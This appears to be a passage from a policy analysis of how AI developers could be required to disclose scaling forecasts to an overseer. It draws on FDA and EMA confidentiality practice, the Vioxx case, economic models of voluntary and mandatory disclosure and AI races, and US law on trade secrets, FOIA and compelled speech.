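Companies will share secrets with an agency more readily if leaks are rare and punished. FDA guidance on access to records lists the Trade Secrets Act and section 331(j) of the drug law among the statutes that bind its staff. Under either law, an employee who reveals a company's trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year, and the Trade Secrets Act also requires dismissal. Each review team gets a copy of the technical section it needs, and other staff may consult the full archived copy for official business. Outside experts on the agency's advisory committees may receive a summary.

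The FDA protects both trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Section 20.61 of its rules (eCFR) defines a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making a product, with a direct link to production. Confidential commercial information is broader and covers valuable business data of a type companies normally keep private. General trade-secret law also covers more than the FDA's definition of a trade secret, and Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018) cites a court decision that clinical study reports can qualify as trade secrets. Under the FDA's definition, an AI developer's training recipe would probably be a trade secret, while a failed forecast would need protection as confidential commercial information.

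If someone requests a record that the company has marked confidential, and the FDA thinks it may have to release the record, the agency must try to notify the company. The company then has 10 working days to object. If the FDA rejects the objection, the company has another 5 working days to ask a court to stop the release.

The FDA keeps almost everything secret until it approves a drug. It won't even confirm that an application for human trials exists unless that is already public, according to the rule on FindLaw. Under the 2001 edition of the FDA disclosure rule, the public could see summaries of the safety and effectiveness data after approval, along with side-effect reports without patients' names and correspondence between the company and the agency, but not manufacturing methods or exact formulas. Since 2007 the FDA has also had to publish its own reviews of drugs with new active ingredients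 within 30 days of approval. Turner and colleagues used this kind of material for their audits.

An AI regulator could divide a developer's scaling evidence in the same way, publishing old forecasts and test results after a model's release but keeping the training recipe secret permanently.

### Clinical reports in Europe and rejection letters in America

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes more of what companies submit than the FDA does. Under a policy it adopted in 2014, it posts companies' own clinical reports once it has approved or rejected an application or the company has withdrawn it. Companies propose redactions, and the agency decides which to accept. In the first year, it rejected most of those proposed on commercial grounds. But the EMA suspended publication in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam, made an exception for Covid-19 products, and began a gradual restart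 in 2023.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) checks company data less thoroughly than the FDA. It has traditionally judged drugs from company reports without routinely receiving patient-level data, although it has been testing a change to that practice. The FDA can redo a company's analysis but publishes less of the evidence than the EMA does, so neither agency is a complete model for regulating AI.

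When the FDA won't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For years, the agency mostly left it to companies to tell the public what was in these letters. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons in the letters. Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recounts this history in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

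In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that all of them concerned drugs that had later won approval and that most were already public. The FDA went further that September, when it posted 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future ones promptly.

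The FDA has applied the policy inconsistently since then. It paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, which wanted notice before letters were published. In June, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that releasing letters for unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own rules, according to RAPS. In July, the FDA confirmed the pause and then published 14 more letters within days, Fierce Biotech reported. In October, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) committed the agency to being as open as possible about its reasons. A month later, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of another pause. But *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) noted that by 2 December the FDA had posted two letters it sent in mid-to-late November.

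Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, had considered publishing the letters but decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them, not industry's objections. An AI overseer that promises to publish part of what it receives would need to budget for the same work. If developers had to file a public version along with the confidential one, they would take on much of that work, but someone would still have to check that the public version didn't leave out too much.

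### Vioxx: the data arrived and little happened

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how a regulator can receive a timely warning and still act slowly. When the FDA approved it in May 1999, the safety data covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke, according to the FDA. Merck then ran a larger trial, VIGOR, to test whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but 0.5% of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports.

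Merck sent these results to the FDA in June 2000, arguing that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx was harmless. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. The 8,076 patients were split about evenly, so the percentages mean roughly 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. For Merck's explanation to account for the whole gap, naproxen would have to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS there had been "very little evidence" for the theory.

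Merck also did not fully present some of the information it had. Using internal documents from later lawsuits, Psaty and Kronmal reported in 2008 that Merck's own analysis of two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had shown, by April 2001, about three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on placebo. In the update it sent the FDA that July, Merck counted deaths differently, which made the gap look smaller. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes how the published article on another trial left out some patients' deaths.

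The FDA put VIGOR before a public committee of outside experts in February 2001. By Woodcock's account, the committee concluded that nobody knew what had caused the difference, and that the label should describe the difference. That September the agency warned Merck that its advertising "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings", according to CBS News. The label changed in April 2002, which was 22 months after the data arrived. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, researchers had urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but it didn't.

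Weak legal powers explain part of the delay. Once a drug was on the market, the FDA had to negotiate label changes and couldn't simply order a new safety study. Vioxx (rofecoxib) brought in billions of dollars a year, so Merck had little reason to hurry. *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, a file on the drug, dates the plan for a study of heart risks to 2002. The evidence eventually came from APPROVe, a trial meant to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. It found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*. Because the trial compared Vioxx with placebo, the difference couldn't be explained by naproxen protecting the heart.

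Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. Topol's *Failing the Public Health* (2004) blamed both Merck and the FDA. Estimates of the American death toll vary widely. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites 40,000 to 60,000, while *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 10,000.

The 2007 law that expanded trial reporting also gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes. An AI overseer would need a similar power, since a scaling forecast will often be ambiguous in the way VIGOR's results were. If a developer says a jump in hacking scores came from an easier test, the overseer should be able to order the developer to repeat the evaluation with the old test by a fixed date.

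### Staff and fees

The FDA needs staff to use its powers, and when it is short-staffed, even companies that file on time can wait for a review. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 openings in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before. By December it again had an acting commissioner, and Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expected no permanent one before the end of President Trump's term.

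Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug program. Under a 1992 law, they pay a fee with each application, and the agency commits to target dates for its decisions. The fee for an application with clinical data is about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. The money made reviews faster, but it may also have encouraged rushed decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data behind this finding.

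AI developers could easily afford the fees. An office of 100 specialists at $500,000 each, including overhead, would cost $50 million a year. But the office would depend on a small number of companies. If five shared the bill equally, losing one would cut the office's budget by a fifth, and each company would know this. A levy set by law for several years, or ordinary tax funding, would be safer than fees the companies can renegotiate often.

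### What an AI overseer has and lacks

Four features make the FDA's access useful, and AI overseers have only some of them.

| Feature of drug regulation | Position of AI overseers |
|---|---|
| Companies need approval to sell | No general equivalent for AI models in the US or the EU |
| Withholding or falsifying data is punishable | Partly, under the EU's AI Act and some US state laws |
| Data arrive in standard formats | No common format for scaling evidence |
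| The agency can redo the analysis | Some can test finished models, but they don't routinely get the runs behind a forecast |

The need for approval probably matters most. A drug company that answers slowly delays its own sales, whereas an AI developer can usually keep training and selling in the meantime. Large fines can replace some of that pressure if the overseer knows what to ask for. Requiring approval only for sales would also miss models that a company uses only internally. The IND is a closer fit for those models because the FDA reviews the plan before the experiment starts. A developer could file its forecast 30 days before a large training run, while still preparing the hardware, and go ahead if the overseer raised no objection.

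Standard formats would be the easiest to add. A table with one row per run, listing its size, data, compute, settings and scores, would let an overseer refit the curves on a laptop. The overseer could leave out the smallest model or try an S-shaped curve and see how much the forecast changed.

An overseer could repeat some of the small runs, much as the FDA tests drug samples. One modern graphics processor that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second would finish a run of 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours, and a thousand of them would finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about the same time. But the overseer would need the training data and the recipe, which developers guard most closely. Inspectors could avoid taking copies by watching the company repeat a run that the inspectors picked at random.

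### Acting on harm that hasn't happened

Critics of the comparison can point out that drug trials measure harm in real people, while scaling evidence only forecasts the abilities of a model that nobody has built yet, and the forecast may be wrong. A disclosure duty modeled on the FDA's rules could therefore burden developers with reports about dangers that never appear, and might lead a regulator to delay a harmless model.

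But drug companies have to report predicted harm too. Under the safety-reporting rule, a company has 15 days to tell the FDA about animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, such as signs that a drug causes cancer or birth defects. It must report these findings even if no patient has gotten sick and even if someone else ran the study.

Drug developers even use a kind of scaling law to choose the first human dose. An FDA guidance document from 2005 starts with the highest dose that did no harm in animals, adjusts it for body size and then divides by a safety factor, normally 10:

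first human dose = safe animal dose / (k × 10)

Doses are per kilogram of body weight, and k is about 6.2 for rats. If rats tolerate 50 mg/kg, the equivalent human dose is about 8 mg/kg, and the first volunteers get no more than 0.8 mg/kg. The tenfold reduction leaves a margin for error in extrapolating from an animal that weighs a few hundred grams to a person.

A safety margin between animal and human doses isn't always enough. In 2006, six men in a London trial of the antibody TGN1412 suffered multiple organ failure after a dose 500 times smaller than one monkeys had tolerated. Regulators then demanded more caution with first human doses, but they still rely on animal data.

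Toxicologists also have decades of experience comparing animal results with what later happened to people. AI forecasters have only a few large training runs a year to learn from, and a limited track record of predicting dangerous capabilities. It is therefore hard to justify blocking a training run based on a scaling forecast alone. Reporting requires less certainty, because a false alarm creates some paperwork for the developer and some reading for the overseer. A duty to report within 15 days any forecast that gives a planned model at least a 10% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold would be closer to the existing rule for animal findings than to the rule for approving drugs.

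## How a duty to disclose changes what companies test: economic models

A drug company has to run trials to get approval, so the FDA has results to review. Testing duties for AI developers are weaker. If a rule only requires developers to report what they find, a developer may be able to avoid reporting bad results by not testing for them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, along with whether companies need a legal duty to disclose at all.

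### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the classic argument against a legal duty in 1981. Suppose five developers have each measured how dangerous their next model is, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, and each can prove its score at no cost. Customers want safe models and assume that a silent developer is as dangerous as the average silent developer. If all five stay silent, that average is 3, so the developer with a score of 1 gains by publishing. The average then rises to 3.5, so the developer with a score of 2 publishes too. The developers with scores of 3 and 4 follow for the same reason, until only the most dangerous developer is silent and everyone can work out its score. Economists call this process unraveling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) goes through the same steps.

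In 1998 the National Restaurant Association fought a rule that made every restaurant in Los Angeles County display a hygiene grade. Its opposition suggests that unraveling doesn't work reliably. If it did, a disclosure law would change nothing, and only the worst companies would have any reason to oppose one.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unraveling happens only if outsiders know that a silent company has something to disclose. Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. They do so even when releasing the forecast wouldn't affect the company's future earnings.

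Take danger scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Three-quarters of developers have run a study and know their score, and outsiders can't tell which ones. In equilibrium, a developer that knows its score publishes it if it is below 67 and otherwise says nothing. The silent group then consists of the quarter of developers that never ran a study, with an average score of 50, and another quarter that are hiding bad results, with an average of 83. The overall average is 67, so no developer gains by changing its decision. One study in three stays hidden, and those are the results an overseer most needs. In general, the cutoff t, as a share of the maximum score, is

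t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

where p is the share of developers that have run a study. If p rises from 75% to 96%, the cutoff rises from 67 to 83. Only when p reaches 100% does everyone disclose.

Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firms have information. This is a good argument for a public register of studies, even one that keeps the results secret. A register would have the most effect on studies of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders already assume that a large developer has forecast its next model's loss, but few would know whether it had studied how much more its models can help with biological weapons as they scale.

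Unraveling can fail for other reasons too:

- Outsiders can't verify a scaling curve without the runs behind it.
- The people who would suffer from a cyberattack are mostly not the developer's customers. A company that buys a coding assistant has little reason to punish the seller for silence about risks to strangers.
- Developers want to impress investors but reassure regulators, so silence doesn't point clearly in one direction.
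- Secrecy can have a legitimate commercial purpose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that companies can use trade-secret claims to shield behavior that harms the public, and that disclosure may be worth its costs even when the claims have merit.

Companies sometimes volunteer bad news, and *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows how uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can lead them to do so systematically. So publishing one alarming result does not show that a developer publishes all of them.

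### Why a duty can discourage looking

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models how requiring companies to disclose product risks affects their decision to investigate those risks.

In their model, each firm sells a product whose expected harm, h, it doesn't know. It can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm reveals h when it is lower than what consumers assume about silent firms, and otherwise keeps quiet. Finding out can therefore raise its profit but never lower it, apart from the cost of the research. Under mandatory disclosure, a bad result reduces sales. The value of the information to the firm is then

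E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

where π(h) is the firm's profit when consumers know that the harm is h, and E means the average over possible values. This is still positive, because a firm that knows h can set a better price. But it is always lower than the value under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms investigate. When demand is a straight line, the information is worth only half as much to the firm as to society, so firms under a disclosure duty investigate too little.

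Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which. Their case for voluntary disclosure depends on good news, since firms would keep bad news hidden. More firms investigate than under mandatory disclosure, some learn that their products are safer than expected, and customers who would have stayed away buy them.

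That benefit matters little to an AI overseer, which mainly needs the bad news. But the model also leaves out a benefit of private testing. Firms in the model can't make a product safer after learning h, but a real AI developer that discovers a dangerous skill can add safeguards without telling anyone. A rule that discouraged testing would also prevent those safeguards.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure can lead people to gather too much information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. An AI company wastes money in a similar way when it keeps running tests to find a flattering score to advertise.

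The law can discourage testing even without a disclosure duty. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) points out that if a model can infer classified nuclear information, anyone who prompts it to do so could face criminal penalties. For some illegal capabilities, such as designing a controlled substance, testing whether the model's answer works could be a crime. A duty to report such results would need to come with legal protection for the tests.

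### One study under three rules

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer is deciding whether to run a scaling study of hacking skill before a large training run.

The study costs $5 million. There is an 80% chance that the result will be reassuring, and showing it to customers would then be worth $10 million to the developer. There is a 20% chance that the study will show the planned model crossing a dangerous threshold. If nobody else learns this, the developer quietly makes fixes that prevent embarrassing incidents, which is worth $15 million to it. If an overseer learns it, the developer has to add strong safeguards and delay the release, at a net cost of $60 million.

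A model that crosses the threshold causes an expected $1 billion of harm to other people if the developer does nothing, $800 million after quiet fixes and $200 million with strong safeguards.

Under voluntary disclosure, the study is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 − 5 = $6 million to the developer, so the developer runs it. Mandatory disclosure lowers that value to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 − 5 = −$9 million, so the developer skips it.

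| Rule | Does the developer run the study? | Developer's expected gain | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | $6 million | $160 million |
| Mandatory disclosure | No | $0 | $200 million |
| Mandatory testing and disclosure, thorough study | Yes | −$9 million | $40 million |
| Mandatory testing and disclosure, weak study | Yes | −$2 million | $120 million |

A disclosure duty by itself gives the worst result for the public, but only because the quiet fixes protect other people. If they didn't, expected harm would be $200 million under voluntary disclosure too.

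Requiring the study as well reduces harm by far the most. Harm, the $5 million study and an average of $12 million for safeguards total $57 million, compared with $165 million for harm and testing under voluntary disclosure. But the requirement also gives the developer a reason to test badly. If weak elicitation made half of the alarming cases look reassuring, using it would save the developer $7 million on average and triple the harm to others. Under voluntary disclosure, the thorough study would have been worth $0.5 million more to the developer than the weak one, because the developer wanted to know the answer.

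*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities for AI reliability and security, raises a similar concern that developers may invest too little in measuring hidden abilities because they can gain from understating what their models can do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the problem to banks gaming regulators' stress tests, and notes that economists haven't yet worked out when an AI regulator should inspect or what it should look for.

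The result also changes if the developer needs the study anyway. If the same runs helped it plan its training budget, and that help was worth more than $9 million, it would run them even under a disclosure duty. Much scaling evidence is useful for planning in this way, so a duty to disclose the forecast that managers used to approve a large run should discourage very little testing. The duty is most likely to discourage studies whose only purpose is to find out about a risk, and for those an overseer probably has to require the test as well as the result.

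### Requiring the test

Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate. In practice, they note, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require tests of how long the brake cables last. A rule that specified 100 hacking exercises and a token budget would leave similar gaps and go out of date much faster than a brake test.

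A minimal test can also do harm if companies treat it as all they have to do. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* describes a game-theory model by researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon in which poorly targeted or lax rules lead companies to cut their own safety spending and shift responsibility to others.

An overseer could avoid writing the test by treating a missing study as bad news. In the example, a developer without a study would have to adopt the $60 million safeguards. It would choose to run the study, because its average loss would then be $9 million instead of a certain $60 million. The law would thus create the pressure to test that unraveling was supposed to create in the market. The overseer would still need to judge whether the study was good enough, since the developer would prefer the weak one.

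US chemicals policy offers some evidence on what happens when companies have a duty to disclose but no duty to test. A 1976 law required companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency any safety data they had on a new chemical, but generally didn't require them to produce any. In 2005, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported the agency's estimate that only about 15% of companies' notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. Since 2016, the agency has had to make a finding on a new chemical's safety before the chemical can go on the market. The 15% figure fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because tests cost money and some companies would have skipped them even if they could have kept the results secret.

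Consumer labels are weaker evidence. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily, makers of unhealthier ones often don't, and mandatory labels change what people buy. These findings support Dye's account of selective silence, but we can infer little from them about the incentive to test, because a food company can measure the fat in its product cheaply and probably knows it already.

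Strict liability could also restore developers' incentive to test, because it makes a firm pay for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same outcome, because customers expect full compensation and no longer care about the risk. The firm still wants to know h because it will have to pay for the harm. Under a negligence rule, firms take the legally required care and pay nothing, so the original problem remains. Strict liability would work less well for the worst AI risks, because a developer can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

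### What happens when rivals see the evidence

The models so far consider disclosure to customers or an overseer. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, report 2013, journal article 2016) models what happens when competitors learn about one another's progress.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

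If all capabilities are public, the leader looks at its lead over the second team, Δ, and chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it is at least 1 ahead, it can choose complete safety. When capabilities are private, a team knows only its own capability and takes large risks only if that is low.

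The formulas in the report give these disaster risks for two teams:

| What teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the model, publication makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and capabilities differ widely, but safer when enmity is lower and capabilities differ little. People who cite the model to claim that transparency is dangerous leave out the second finding.

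The assumption that the highest score always wins also matters a lot. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on m, which measures how decisive a small lead is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. In the plotted case, it becomes riskier at m = 6. At that value, a team that cuts its safety level by 0.1 to pull ahead of an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. At m = 1, the same cut raises it to only 52.5%, which hardly justifies the danger.

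Secrecy can speed up a race too. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the public launch of Sputnik by the Soviet Union also prompted the US to speed up. The researchers chose cases that fit, so these are illustrations rather than tests.

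Nobody has measured m for AI. Several developers sell similar models, which suggests that a small lead isn't currently decisive. It could become decisive if the first company to automate AI research then widened its lead.

### How much the models can establish

Models like these can show that an effect is possible and which facts determine its direction, but not how large it is or that it will happen at a real company. The model behind the table above assumes that a team can set its exact level of safety without testing anything, whereas a real developer needs evidence to know what safeguards its AI model requires. So although risk in both columns is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, the table doesn't show that developers should stop running scaling experiments.

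The conclusions also depend on market structure. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), giving each firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the number of firms is above a cutoff.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a two-player race. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe moves raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to the two preregistered hypotheses, neither raising the maximum setback risk from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they played unsafe.

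In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. They also took more risks when behind, although this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings give some support to the worry about showing rivals each other's progress. But the players weren't running AI companies, and the experiment had no version in which progress was secret, so it can't show that secrecy would have been safer.

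### Telling an overseer without telling rivals

Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) observe in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that economists have neglected the question of whom a firm discloses to. For AI developers, the choice of audience may matter more than how much they disclose.

If developers disclose evidence confidentially to an overseer, they know no more about their rivals than before. In the Armstrong model, the risk would stay at 33% or 78% unless the overseer reduced it. Evidence could still leak, and rivals might guess that a competitor was close to a breakthrough if the overseer suddenly ordered it to add safeguards.

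Keeping results from rivals also preserves the incentive to investigate. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their competitors' experiments. If every study of dangerous capabilities became public, a developer could similarly wait for others to pay for the research. This is less of a problem when a study applies only to one company's training method.

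*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, two firms keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good, and the more advanced firm's progress creates a risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits.

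If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain from continuing alone. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 2%. The firm continues while the monthly risk of disaster is 1% and stops once the risk reaches 2%, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms take too long to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection reduces how far they go past the 2% point.

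Faster detection doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped. Very fast detection solves this unless trust is too low, in which case the firms race to disaster however quickly they can see each other stop.

An overseer could supply this information without revealing anyone's scaling curves. When OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026, competitors had to take its word for it. An overseer with access to the company's computing records could have confirmed that the run had stopped, told the other developers within a day, and kept the reason confidential.

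## What disclosure could cost in trade secrets and security

An overseer that promises confidentiality still has to store a developer's evidence, and its staff have to read it. This creates four risks: rivals could learn a better way to train models, foreign states could steal the same information, details useful to attackers could spread, or the government could use what it has learned against the company. A safeguard against one risk can be useless against another. For example, delaying publication by six months removes much of the value of a trade secret, but it doesn't make instructions for a nerve agent any less dangerous.

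### What half the compute is worth

Suppose a developer's small runs show that a new training method halves the compute needed to reach any given capability. The developer can then train a $1 billion model for $500 million, or spend the full $1 billion and get a model that would have cost $2 billion. In the earlier toy scaling law, doubling the effective compute of the 10^25 FLOP run lowers its forecast loss only from 1.816 to 1.795, but without the new method that improvement would cost another $1 billion.

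A rival that obtains the method can save the same share, but only until it would have found something equally good on its own. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates, without giving a source, that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain, so the compute needed for a given capability halves about every five months. An older Epoch AI estimate for language models up to 2023 put the halving time at about eight months.

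At the slower figure, a rival that spends $1 billion on training evenly over a year would save half of eight months' spending, or $333 million, if the method leaked on the first day. It would save $167 million if the leak came four months later, and nothing after eight months. Real spending is much less even, so a leak just before a large training run is worth far more than one just after it. The method may also work less well in another company's setup. Still, savings of a few hundred million dollars would cover the cost of a serious attempt at theft.

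The method could be worth even more to a country that can't buy enough advanced chips because of export controls. A rich American company without the method can make up the difference by buying more compute. For a country with a fixed supply of chips, halving the compute needed is like doubling the supply.

### Which parts of the file rivals want

Most of this value is in the recipe, while most of the warning is in the forecast and its error range.

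| Part of the file | What a rival gains | What an overseer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | A method to copy | Little by itself, but needed to repeat a run |
| Runs with full settings | Most of the recipe | Data to refit the curves and repeat runs |
| Runs with size, compute and scores only | A measure of how far behind it is | Data to refit the curves |
| Abandoned experiments and failed fits | A list of dead ends to avoid | Signs that a forecast is unreliable |
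| Forecast with its error range | A rough idea of what is coming, and when | The warning itself |

A rival could learn that a developer expects its next model to solve between 52 and 62 of 100 hacking exercises and still not know how to build that model. An overseer wouldn't learn what the model will be able to do from the recipe alone.

Even without details of the method, a scaling curve that shows compute can help a rival. The rival might compare it with its own curve and find that another developer needs half as much compute for the same score. It would then know that a better method exists and have good reason to keep looking. Failed experiments also have commercial value, and American trade-secret law can protect them. If a company tried 40 data mixtures at $1 million each and one worked, the list of the other 39 could save a rival up to $39 million.

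Belfield notes that a company may also have training data that its competitors don't know about. Some people allege that more openness about data would expose copyrighted material that companies had scraped, providing evidence for lawsuits. Such lawsuits would be costly for the company, but an overseer has little reason to protect it from them.

### When the government owes money for a secret

The leading US case on data that companies must give the government is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its health and safety data, which the company said had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. The agency could publish some of these data and use them to assess competitors' products.

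The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay for one that it destroys by disclosure. Whether it owed Monsanto anything depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and the government owed nothing.
- From then until September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law promised to protect them. Breaking that promise could amount to taking property.
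- After Congress changed the law in 1978, companies knew how the agency might use or publish their data and accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell. The government again owed nothing.

Even for the middle period, the Court wouldn't block the program and left compensation as the remedy. If Congress promised to keep developers' scaling files secret and later had them published, the government could owe developers a lot of money. An AI law should therefore specify from the start which parts of a scaling file the overseer will publish and when.

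Monsanto got a license in return for its data, but an AI developer in the US needs no license, so a court might not see the same bargain. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins, an ordinary product, as a special benefit, though it distinguished them from hazardous substances. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Both cases make it legally risky to force a developer to publish its training recipe. Confidential disclosure is much safer, because a secret keeps its commercial value if only the overseer learns it.

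### Whether the public could request the files

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, but one exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. When companies were required to submit information, courts had for 45 years generally let agencies withhold it under this exemption only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test and broadened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for the amount each store received in food stamps. Commercial information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, though the Court didn't decide whether the assurance is required.

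A developer's unpublished forecast, filed with a written promise of confidentiality, would almost certainly qualify for the exemption. The exemption may protect too much, since an old forecast that turned out badly wrong would qualify as easily as a valuable recipe. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, which gives people who request old files an argument for release. A fixed publication date in the law would be more reliable. The exemption doesn't let an agency withhold records from Congress, and it doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

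### Free speech and compelled reports

Companies can also object that a reporting duty forces them to speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have let governments require businesses to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the rule has a reasonable purpose and isn't too burdensome. Courts are stricter when a rule forces a company to express an opinion.

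In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a block on a California rule that made online companies write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the law kept those reports confidential. A duty to give scaling evidence to a regulator in confidence could therefore still face a free-speech challenge. A table of training runs looks factual, but a forecast of a model's hacking skill is closer to an opinion. A rule requiring a company to hand over the forecast it already used to approve its training run would probably be easier to defend than one requiring it to write a new assessment of its own dangers.

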